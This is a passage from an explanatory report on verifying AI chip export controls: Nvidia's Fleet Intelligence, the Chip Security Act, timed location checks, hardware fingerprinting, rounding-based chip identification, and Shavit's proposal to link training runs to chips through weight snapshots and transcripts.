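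A simulation's results depend on what the researchers assume about smugglers, and nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. Feldgoise compares the known cases to the visible part of an iceberg. But if a result holds in every scenario the researchers tried, it doesn't depend on choosing one particular assumption within that range.

The comparison also covers only diverted chips per dollar. Inspectors can open a server or question its owner, and the study recommends using them to follow up on what the timed replies reveal. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but he thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

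### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a monitoring service for data-centre chips, Fleet Intelligence, that could support such checks on a large scale. Customers join by installing a small program, called an agent, on their servers. According to Nvidia, the agent collects data on the chips' power use, temperature, workload, errors and connections, as well as on the server and its network, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

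The service also runs attestation once a day or on request. It supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but attestation works only on the last two. The H100s in the running example are Hopper chips, so the service could produce an inventory of them but no signed proof of their identity. The verifier would have to get that proof through Nvidia's separate attestation tools.

Nvidia's description gives little detail about location. Customers can view their chips by zone, meaning a group of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud site, and the zone seems to be a label the customer assigns. The evidence that the service measures delay comes from press reports. In December 2025 an Nvidia official said that the software would use delays in communication with Nvidia's servers to estimate where a chip was, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech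 to curb AI processor smuggling*. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese article based on a report in The Register, also lists network delay among the data the agent sends. If Nvidia also runs the landmark servers, a verifier depends on the company for both the chip's location and its identity.

The service was optional in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use it, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where the chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

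Nvidia told CBS News that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single frontier cluster has. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

The new requirement applies only to cloud providers, so it also misses the distributors and shell companies that have often been involved in smuggling cases and allegedly never meant to run the chips. Nvidia's checks after delivery might catch some of these companies.

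### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export, and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Chip makers would have had 180 days to comply.

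The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. The Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for every covered chip exported to a foreign country or moved within one. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits are one option. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

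The central test is therefore whether a chip has reached a forbidden country, which is the easier of the two tasks that Brass and Aarne described. A chip that moved from one Malaysian data centre to another would pass this test, though a separate reporting duty might cover the move. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, companies would have to tell the Commerce Department if an exported chip was found outside the place named in its licence application.

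Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The objection seems sound, but the Commerce Department could require surprise visits in its rules.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate's draft of that act contained a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the measure in the final text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites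 a Politico report that he had never before signalled support for the group of chip bills that includes this one.

As of 4 December 2026, the Act was not law. Negotiators expected to release the final defence bill within days, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

Eastland describes the required mechanism as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text allows either, Nvidia could argue that Fleet Intelligence already meets the requirement, even though CSET's researchers concluded that inventory tools aren't secure enough. The Commerce Department would then have to decide whether a list of chips reported by the customer's own servers is enough, or whether each chip must also send a signed and timed reply.

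### Is the method ready?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies by quoting Nvidia as having said that location software is "technically feasible to develop".

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a stronger claim from MIT Technology Review. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Foster cosponsors the Act, so his account isn't strong evidence by itself. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet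 Intelligence abroad is better evidence, because the company would hardly require customers to use a tool it thought couldn't work.

It is therefore difficult now to defend calling location checks "infeasible", at least for chips that are switched on and connected to the internet. The objection that they are "untested" still has some force, because Alpay and Alpay measured a few rented machines whose operators weren't trying to deceive anyone, while the Act would apply to very large numbers of chips, some of them held by smugglers.

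Another objection is that the Act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes. Supporters answer that the bill doesn't require a particular technology, so companies can choose a cheap one. IAPS adds that reliable location checks might help honest exporters, because governments could rely less on export bans and licence requirements covering whole countries.

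### The dispute over backdoors

Software that reports to an outside company gives attackers another target. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* treats location tracking as both a risk and a distraction. The CAIS Action Fund says a software update to existing security features would introduce no new weakness in the hardware, which may be true but doesn't address weaknesses in the software.

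Lava's discovery of the B300s in October 2026 is a fair example of the problem. The Vanguard USA reports that operators had left a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, so anyone could read the chips' models and unique identifiers. Nvidia has since fixed a serious flaw in the tool that also let outsiders crash it. The tool wasn't Fleet Intelligence, though the two share some of Nvidia's monitoring software.

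Other security specialists believe that location checks can be built without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data, according to TRT World. Their view is supported by the fact that a landmark server needs only the chip's identity and how long its reply took, and nothing about the model or its data. Fleet Intelligence collects far more because Nvidia designed it to help operators run their data centres.

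The Chinese government's objection is political as well as technical. Its main cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, giving the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies this. Anyone can search the agent's published source code for hidden commands, which supports the denial for the agent itself, but much of the chip's behaviour depends on firmware, which outsiders can't easily check.

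A timed reply doesn't by itself let anybody control a chip. But in their 2024 proposal, Brass and Aarne discussed "region locking", in which a chip would slow down or stop working if nobody could verify its location. A Chinese buyer might reasonably fear that a feature that now only reports a chip's location could later disable the chip. A treaty would have to address this fear openly, perhaps with firmware that both sides had examined and that had no way to switch the chip off.

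Even without a backdoor, Beijing would have reason to object to a system that lets an American company see where China's chips are and how heavily they are used. The CAIS Action Fund stresses that, under the Act, companies rather than the government would show that their chips were in authorised places. That may reassure an American cloud provider, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese one, which would still be reporting to Nvidia.

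### Chips that don't answer

A chip must have power and a network connection to answer a challenge. It can't answer from a crate, a ship or a warehouse shelf, where many diversions are supposed to have happened. In the dummy-server case, the buyer could have explained any failure to answer by saying that the servers were still in storage.

If every exported chip had to give its first reply within, say, 60 days of delivery, the verifier would have a reason to investigate any chip that hadn't replied by then. There could still be an innocent explanation, since owners store spares, send chips for repair and scrap them. The verifier could use an up-to-date chip registry to see which chips had a recorded reason for not replying.

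Some data centres are kept off the internet for security. The CAIS Action Fund says the option of on-site audits would protect these sites. This seems a sensible exception, but it gives up the low cost that made timed replies attractive, and an evasive owner may prefer occasional visits to an hourly check. Under a treaty, inspectors could instead put a landmark server inside the building and collect its signed records at their next visit.

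### Replies from the wrong place

Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that timing alone can't detect a relay, in which something else answers for the chip. In their B200 test, a network port on the server sent the timed reply, so the test located the server's internet connection and only indirectly the GPU. They propose to address this with a physical fingerprint of the GPU, but fingerprinting a B200 took about 2.5 seconds, so it could hardly be part of a reply that arrived in under a millisecond.

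The device key is a better defence, provided that only the chip can produce the timed reply. A go-between near the landmark server would then have to pass the challenge to the chip and wait for its answer. The extra journey would make the chip seem farther away than the go-between, so using one wouldn't help. A different genuine chip could answer quickly from the declared site, but its identifier wouldn't match the one in the registry.

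This defence fails if somebody copies the key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an owner with physical access might be able to extract the key. A computer with the copied key could then answer from Malaysia while the chip worked in China. The owner would have to extract each chip's key separately, but that might be worthwhile for a few hundred chips.

### What the chips were doing there

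If all 10,000 chips in the running example answered a server near the declared site every hour for 60 days, they would send 14.4 million replies, which is not much data for a modern computer. If the keys were safe, fast replies would be very good evidence of where the chips were throughout that period. However, the verifier must collect the replies during the run, because a fast reply today is not evidence of where a chip was last spring. The method therefore couldn't have settled the dispute over DeepSeek's V3 after the model came out.

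The replies would be just as fast if the chips had spent those 60 days running a chatbot. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be providing regional cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Chinese developers have rented chips in Southeast Asia, and a location check would correctly show that those chips were where they should be.

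## Recognising a chip by its physical behaviour

Attestation reports and timed location checks both rely on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who copied the key could imitate the chip. A *hardware fingerprint* might avoid this problem. It is a measurement of small manufacturing differences that distinguishes even two chips of the same product. Nobody has to install it, so it might also suit a verifier who doesn't trust the chip's maker.

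### Why chips of one design differ

A factory prints the same circuits on every die, but never perfectly. *ClusterBench* (2026), a paper on testing computer clusters, explains that variations in the manufacturing process change how fast a die can run and how much current it leaks. The chip's power management turns these variations into differences in performance, because a leakier die reaches its power or temperature limit sooner and has to slow down.

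The differences between chips are large enough to matter in ordinary use. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) measured more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in five large computing centres. Performance varied by 8 per cent on average, and by up to 22 per cent, even though the GPUs within each cluster were the same product. *PAL* (2024), a paper on assigning jobs in such clusters, reports that slow GPUs stay slow from day to day and that temperature explains only part of the variation.

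Identifying a chip takes many measurements of it, because a cluster of 10,000 will contain many chips with almost the same overall speed. An H200 has 132 processing units, each slightly different from its neighbours, and comparing them gives a much more detailed pattern than one overall speed.

According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on identifying processors, a fingerprint must vary enough to distinguish a device from those around it, and must stay stable over time and under outside disturbance. *CPU-Auth* acknowledges that fingerprints are inherently less secure than a dedicated security component, but they are cheaper and easier to use on a large scale.

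### Physically unclonable functions

A *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, is a piece of hardware that turns a challenge into a response that depends on its manufacturing differences. "Unclonable" means that nobody, not even the manufacturer, should be able to make a second piece with the same responses, because the differences are too fine to control.

In one kind, the arbiter PUF, a signal travels down two paths designed to be the same length, and the circuit records which copy arrives first. The challenge selects the paths, and tiny differences in the wires and transistors determine which copy is faster. An attacker with the right microscope may be able to read a stored key because it is always in the chip, whereas a PUF's response doesn't exist until the chip produces it.

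Chip makers can build PUFs into their chips, but some chips contain usable ones by accident. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, searched for them in ordinary PC parts. They found usable PUFs in Nvidia GPUs but none in several other components.

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna et al., 2022) showed that even a web page could tell apart graphics chips of the same model. Its program gives some of the chip's processing units a slow task while the others finish quickly, times the whole job, and repeats it with a different selection of units. Among ten PCs with the same Nvidia graphics card, it identified the right one 95.8 per cent of the time. Accuracy was lower on some other hardware, falling to 63.7 per cent among 23 PCs with the same type of Intel graphics. When the researchers swapped the processors of two PCs, the timing pattern moved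 with the processor, but swapping the hard drives had no effect.

### Enrolment before sale, challenge afterwards

Tee and Happel propose using fingerprints instead of keys for location checks. Before a chip is sold, the verifier runs a fingerprint program on it and records the results, a step called *enrolment*. After the sale, a trusted server regularly sends the chip a request to run the program again. The server compares the new results with the recorded ones to check the chip's identity, and times the reply to check how far away the chip is.

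The program starts from a *seed*, a number that changes the result, like the random number in a one-time challenge. At enrolment the verifier records each chip's results for many random seeds. It later uses each seed only once, so that results recorded during earlier checks are useless.

Each check needs its own seed, so more frequent checks make enrolment longer. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel's test used eight runs to record each result. At that rate, hourly checks over the 60 days of the running example would need 1,440 seeds and more than nine hours of measurement per chip before sale. Daily checks would need 60 seeds and 23 minutes.

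The verifier also has to keep the list of seeds secret, because an owner who knew them could record all the answers in advance. If Nvidia enrolled the chips, the verifier would again have to rely on Nvidia. A neutral body could enrol them instead, but it would need access to every chip before delivery.

The owner in the running example already has the H100s. An inspector could still enrol them during a visit, but a later match would show only that a chip was one the inspector had measured, not that it was one Nvidia had sold.

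### A race between processing units

Tee and Happel's program makes the chip's processing units race one another, an idea they took from earlier work by Hohentanner and colleagues. Each unit reads a shared counter in memory and adds one to it, so the number it reads shows its place in the order of arrival. The program repeats the race many times and combines the numbers from all the units into one list, which is the fingerprint.

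The seed determines which of a unit's many parallel threads takes part in each round and how long it waits before starting. The program runs a warm-up first and periodically makes all the units wait for one another. Tee and Happel arrived at this design by trial and error because Nvidia keeps the details of its chips secret. This secrecy also makes it hard to predict what might disturb the fingerprint.

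They tested the program on 24 rented H200s, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they put eight runs in the register and kept two for testing. They compared fingerprints by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers, then matched each test run to the closest fingerprint in the register.

| Method | Correct chip found | 95 per cent confidence interval |
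|---|---|---|
| One test run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two test runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

In a further test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints, as the method requires.

These are good results for chips of one product. But the confidence intervals reflect the number of runs, all of which came from the same 24 chips. Those chips make only 276 pairs, whereas the 10,000 chips in the running example make about 50 million. The test could easily have missed a kind of resemblance that occurs once in 10,000 pairs.

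The test was also easier than a real check because the right chip was always in the register, so the program only had to choose the closest of 24. A verifier would also have to reject chips that had never been enrolled, and so would need a limit on how much two fingerprints from the same chip may differ. Setting that limit could be difficult, since Tee and Happel found that runs on the same chip occasionally differed a lot.

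### Maps of memory delays

Alpay and Alpay measure how long each processing unit takes to read from different parts of the chip's memory. The delay depends on where the unit and the data are, so together the delays form a kind of map.

In a stability test, an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, ran at full load for six hours while the delays of its units were mapped about once a minute. A typical unit's delay varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 per cent of the average. This is very steady, but the test covered only one card at a fairly constant temperature.

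The maps also show what type of chip is running. The V100, H200 and B200 come from different generations of Nvidia chips, and their memory is laid out differently:

| Chip | Processing units | Memory layout | Extra delay for reading across the divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | Undivided | None |
| H200 | 132 | Two halves, with 66 units each | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two joined dies, with 74 units each | 30 cycles |

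The extra delay on the B200 is more than 300 times the variation seen on the RTX 5090, so nobody is likely to mistake one layout for another. Measuring the delay could expose a provider who charged for a B200 and supplied a V100. It probably wouldn't have helped in the dispute over DeepSeek's V3, because the H800 and H100 use the same die design and presumably have the same layout.

Alpay and Alpay claim that their method separates individual chips with 100 per cent accuracy. They took the measurements for each processing unit on two chips, 358 units in all, and removed overall differences in speed. A simple program then assigned every unit to the correct chip.

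But the two chips were an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, different products with 170 and 188 processing units, so a verifier could tell them apart by counting the units. The result doesn't show that the method can separate two RTX 5090s, let alone two of the 10,000 H100s in the running example. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and cite earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model differ enough to be told apart.

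The map's stability is also a disadvantage when the owner is the suspect, because the owner can record the map once and then send copies of it. Tee and Happel's seeds are meant to prevent this.

### Searching a large registry

The *false-match rate* is the chance that a fingerprint from one chip passes as another's. Suppose further work reduced it to 1 in 10,000, which would be better than any of these tests can demonstrate. If an inspector found an unknown chip and searched a registry of 100,000, the expected number of wrong candidates would be:

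100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

The inspector would have about ten wrong candidates along with the right one. If errors on different seeds were independent, checking a second seed would cut the expected number of wrong candidates to 0.001. But two physically similar chips might match on every seed, and nobody has tested enough chips to know how often that happens.

Confirming that a chip is the one its owner says it is is much easier, since it takes a single comparison. A random substitute would pass once in 10,000 attempts. However, an owner with 10,000 spare chips could search them for a substitute, and would expect to find about one that would pass for any given chip.

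A stricter limit would reduce false matches but reject more genuine chips, adding to the false alarms that daily checks on 10,000 chips already tend to produce.

### Three seconds is too slow for a location check

The fingerprint program's running time causes a more serious problem for Tee and Happel's proposal. In a timed location check, every millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance. The program takes 2.9 seconds to run, so a 1 per cent uncertainty in its running time (29 milliseconds) makes the chip's distance uncertain by about 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen.

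To place a chip within 100 km, the verifier would have to know its running time to about 0.03 per cent. The verifier would need a separate running time for each chip, because GPUs of the same product differ so much in speed. A single chip's speed also changes as it works, and these changes differ between chips. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) reports that four A100s in one server differed in how quickly they switched between clock frequencies.

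The owner may also be able to make the program run faster. Tee and Happel mention overclocking (running the chip above its normal speed) and rewriting the program more efficiently. A gain of 1 per cent would give the owner 29 milliseconds to send a challenge from Malaysia to a chip in China and get the answer back.

With the present program, fingerprints seem better suited to inspections than to remote location checks. An inspector at the declared site could disconnect a server from the network, so that no distant chip could respond in its place, and then run the program on the server's chips. A match would be good evidence that the enrolled chips were there, even if somebody had copied their keys.

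### Ageing, temperature, repair and simulation

A data-centre chip may work for years, and nobody has followed a fingerprint for that long. Laor and colleagues tested 21 PCs for 24 days. The accuracy of their fingerprinting fell slightly in one web browser and held steady in another. This is mildly encouraging, but 24 days is less than half of a 60-day training run. Ageing is a particular problem for a method that uses seeds, because the verifier may need an answer years after recording it and can't update the record without revealing the seed.

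Temperature is another open question, since it affects how fast a chip runs. Tee and Happel suggest correcting for its effects or enrolling each chip under a range of conditions, which would multiply enrolment time. They have also not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport or switching the chip off and on again. It would have to survive both if the chip were enrolled at a factory and checked in a data centre on another continent.

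Repairs may be less of a problem, because Laor and colleagues' test with swapped processors suggests that a fingerprint belongs to the chip and not to the computer around it. A technician could therefore probably replace a server's other parts without affecting the fingerprint. A replacement GPU would need its own enrolment, and a developer could falsely report a repair to bring in an unenrolled chip. An update to the chip's software might also change the timings the fingerprint depends on, though none of these tests covered that.

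The hardest question is whether an owner could predict a chip's answers without running the program on it. Trying every seed is impractical if there are enough of them. A 32-bit seed has 4.3 billion possible values, and trying them all would take one chip almost 400 years. But an owner with undisturbed access could collect 1.8 million answers in 60 days and use them to build a simulation of the chip. Tee and Happel say that ruling this out would take repeated attempts to break the method, and that inside knowledge of the chips would help greatly.

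They also suggest developing many different fingerprint programs and keeping some secret, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones might still be caught. This could deter cheating, but the verifier would have to run the secret programs at enrolment too, before the owner received the chip.

### Inferring the type of chip from a model's answers

Another line of research identifies hardware from rounding errors in a model's output, without running any special program on the hardware. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504, because the format can't represent −65,503, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

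Different types of chip add numbers in different orders. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026) describes a sum whose exact answer is 1. An A100 gives 0.99999994 and an H100 gives 0.99999905. A language model does billions of such calculations for each word, and the small errors occasionally change which word it outputs.

*Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) proposed using these deviations to identify hardware. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues applied the idea to GPUs running modern language models in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024). They sent requests to a known model and trained a program to recognise patterns in the probabilities the model assigned to possible words. Given 18 possible combinations of chip, number format and software, the program identified the right one 83.9 per cent of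 the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing.

The method failed to distinguish two similar Nvidia cards, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, because they calculate in the same way. The results also change with the number of requests the chip handles at once. When Zhang and colleagues didn't have the model itself to study, their best results were only about three times better than chance. The main tests of this kind measured whether the program could recognise number formats rather than chips.

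Wimbauer and colleagues identified chips using only the text of a model's answers. They asked three small models questions with finely balanced answers, such as whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. When the models chose their most likely word every time, the researchers could always tell whether the chip was an H100, an A100 or an L4, a smaller Nvidia chip. Most chatbots add some randomness to this choice, and when the researchers did the same, average accuracy fell to between 58 and 78 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The method also requires practice on copies of the system being tested, so it may not work at all on the private systems of companies such as OpenAI or Google.

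Rounding can't identify an individual chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports bit-identical results from running the same model on A100s from two cloud companies, with the same software and settings. Manufacturing differences affect how quickly a chip reaches an answer, but not the answer itself. Rounding can therefore, at best, support a claim about which type of chip was used, while a physical fingerprint supports a claim about which individual chip it was.

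A rounding pattern doesn't prove that a particular chip was present, because software can imitate it. Cankaya wrote a program that exactly reproduces the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, and Badash and colleagues did the same for matrix multiplication. A developer could forge a small number of answers this way, but imitating a whole chatbot service would be far too slow. The server processor that Cankaya considers has a peak speed of about 27 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100, and imitating the rounding slows it at least tenfold.

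Even a reliable test would identify the chips serving the model, not the ones that trained it. The rounding errors arise while a chip computes an answer, and the owner can copy the finished model to any suitable hardware. If a company trained a model on smuggled H200s and served it from lawfully bought A100s, its answers would show the rounding of an A100. The test could help a customer who is paying for H100s and suspects that the provider is using something cheaper, but an export-control officer would learn very little from it about the training run.

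## Linking a training run to particular chips

A chip's serial number, signed report, location and physical fingerprint stay the same whatever the chip computes. To learn what the chips did, a verifier needs records from the training run and a way to link those records to the chips.

In 2023, Shavit proposed a scheme for linking a training run to particular chips that includes the chip-owner directory described earlier. His main idea is to use the model's weights as evidence. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide the weights into pieces called *shards* and spread them across the chips. Every training step changes the weights, so a copy of the shard in a chip's memory is evidence of which run the chip was working on and how far the run had progressed.

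### From a snapshot to an inspection

The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies its shard to storage that the developer controls. This copy is a *snapshot*.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the snapshot. It either stores the hash in a part of the chip that only firmware can write to, or signs it with the device key and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
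3. The developer keeps a *training transcript* of every run, a record detailed enough for somebody to repeat parts of the run.
4. An inspector picks chips at random from the registry, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching snapshot and a transcript that accounts for it.
6. The verifier repeats parts of the transcript to check that it is genuine, then checks whether the run broke any rules.

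The hash keeps the weights secret but stops the developer from substituting a different snapshot later. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could put other weights in memory just before each snapshot. Two different runs would practically never produce the same shard by coincidence, because a shard contains millions or billions of values.

In his calculations, Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At this rate, the 10,000 chips in the running example would record about 60,000 hashes in 60 days, though about 25 chips would, by chance, record none. More frequent snapshots would slow training, because the other chips may have to wait while one pauses.

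### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the developer used 100 of its 10,000 chips, or 1 per cent, for an undeclared run. By the formula used earlier for missing chips, a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them requires this many random inspections:

n = ln 0.10 / ln 0.99 ≈ 230

The total number of chips hardly matters. If the developer had a million chips and used 10,000 of them for the undeclared run, 230 inspections would still be enough.

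A chip is incriminating only if it took a snapshot during the undeclared run, so Shavit's formula also includes the chance of that. Simplified to one inspection after the run, it is:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f × (1 − e^(−r × t)))

Here *p* is the chance of detection the inspector wants, *f* is the fraction of chips that took part, *r* is the number of snapshots per day, and *t* is the length of the run in days. For a 60-day run, the answer is still about 230 because nearly every chip would have taken a snapshot. For a 10-day run, it rises to 364.

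This is a sensitive test. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100 H100s would perform only about 2 × 10^23 operations in 60 days, a fiftieth of the European threshold.

Monitoring the whole world would take far more work. Shavit considered a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding any run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector could examine 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Faster chips make the job harder, because a run of the same size needs fewer of them.

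### Every chip must log, and the verifier must find every chip

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose from a complete list of the developer's chips, but sampling can't establish that the list is complete. It also assumes that every chip on the list takes snapshots. Nvidia would have to write firmware that takes them, refuse to sign any version that doesn't, and stop owners from reinstalling older versions. Shavit points out that Nvidia has already used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. However, many chips already in use lack the necessary security hardware. An owner with unlimited physical access could also defeat the protection on a newer chip, so the scheme relies on inspectors noticing the damage.

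The firmware would also need to locate the weights, which different training programs store in different parts of memory. AI chips also do work that involves no model weights, such as climate modelling. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this work from training, so he would initially exempt some chips from logging. The scheme could then show only that the monitored chips took no part in an undeclared run. That is a serious weakness, because a dishonest developer would use the exempt ones.

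### What the transcript contains

A training transcript has three parts: the settings (including the code and the random seed), the training data in the order the model received it, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. Someone with the right hardware could start from any checkpoint and repeat the next part of the run.

The data and settings are usually among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit therefore proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. It later brings the transcript into the cluster to be checked, and the verifier learns only the results.

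Transcripts also take up a lot of space. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the 200 billion weights in the running example would occupy 400 gigabytes. Saving a checkpoint every hour for 60 days would produce 1,440 copies, or 576 terabytes, plus the extra values the training method keeps for each weight.

Shavit suggests two rules that would make transcripts harder to fake. First, the chips would log a hash of the planned data and settings before training starts. The developer then couldn't invent a history to fit a snapshot, because the snapshot wouldn't exist yet. This rule suits training on a fixed dataset better than reinforcement learning, in which the model can generate much of its data as it goes. Second, every run would have to start from random weights generated from a short seed. Otherwise a developer could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last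 had ended.

### Repeating a segment

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats only parts of it. This technique comes from *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that people could prove they had trained a model they claimed to own. The verifier chooses a checkpoint, trains the model on the next *k* batches of data and compares the result, W′, with the developer's next checkpoint, W:

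‖W′ − W‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The right side, ε, is a small allowance for rounding differences.

In the running example, repeating an hour of training takes 10,000 chip-hours. If a tenth of the 1,440 hourly segments were false, the verifier would have to repeat 22 chosen at random for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. That is only 1.5 per cent of the original work, but it would take a trusted cluster of 100 chips three months. More frequent checkpoints would allow shorter tests but take up more storage, and the verifier would still usually miss a single false segment.

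*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a variation for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider records the work in blocks, and the customer reruns selected blocks inside a trusted execution environment. Each block depends only on the values at its edges, so the customer can check many at once.

The main difficulty is forgery, since researchers have repeatedly produced false records that passed proof-of-learning checks. Shavit's version has to withstand a better-equipped forger, because the developer has the genuine transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the original run cost. He wanted a protocol that required little computation from the verifier and provably required a lot from anyone trying to cheat, but left finding one to future research. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting forged data and code as an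 open problem.

### Why an honest repeat may not match

The allowance for rounding makes forgery easier, so having none would be better. But rounding differs between types of chip. Badash and colleagues found that when an A100 adds 16 products in a 16-bit format, it adds them in two groups of eight. An H100 adds all 16 in one step and keeps one more binary digit during the addition. Training performs such sums continually, and each update builds on the last, so the differences grow.

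*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make results from different chips match exactly. The developer and an outside auditor both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. This removes most differences, but values close to a rounding boundary can still round in different directions. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when its own value is close to the boundary.

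The two sides can then compare hashes instead of distances. They arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a *Merkle tree*, in which each hash summarises the two below it and the top one covers the whole run. If the top hashes differ, they work down the tree to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,440 checkpoints this takes about 11 comparisons, and a judge only has to repeat the disputed segment.

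Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on every pairing of three types of Nvidia GPU. They trained an image model with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The weights matched exactly in every case. Their prototype increased training time by 20 to 40 per cent and auditing time by 30 to 70 per cent.

Both models are tiny by current standards, and the tests didn't cover training spread over many chips. The log would also be very large. For GPT-2 it took at least 18 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. At that rate, the 17 trillion tokens in the running example would need about 600 petabytes, and a larger model would need more because it has more values to log for each token. Nearly all of this would be wasted, since the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged choices per step. Calculating in 64-bit numbers would also lose much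 of the speed that developers gain from 16-bit and 8-bit formats.

Repeating the segment on the same type of chip is simpler. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results this way with suitable software settings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek published software with V4 that makes calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. But a verifier using the same type of chip would depend on hardware whose maker it may not trust.

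A verifier could instead simulate the chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues did this for matrix multiplication, and their results matched real GPUs in all 100,000 random tests. One expert told Baker and colleagues that simulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using one, so simulation could settle a dispute over a few calculations but not over an hour of training.

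### The same weights from other chips

Even a perfect match shows only how the weights were computed, not which chips computed them. If the developer trained its model on 10,000 hidden H100s while the declared ones ran a chatbot, the transcript could still be truthful about the data, settings and checkpoints, and every repeated segment would then match. The rounding might show that the chips were H100s, but it would be the same on any H100.

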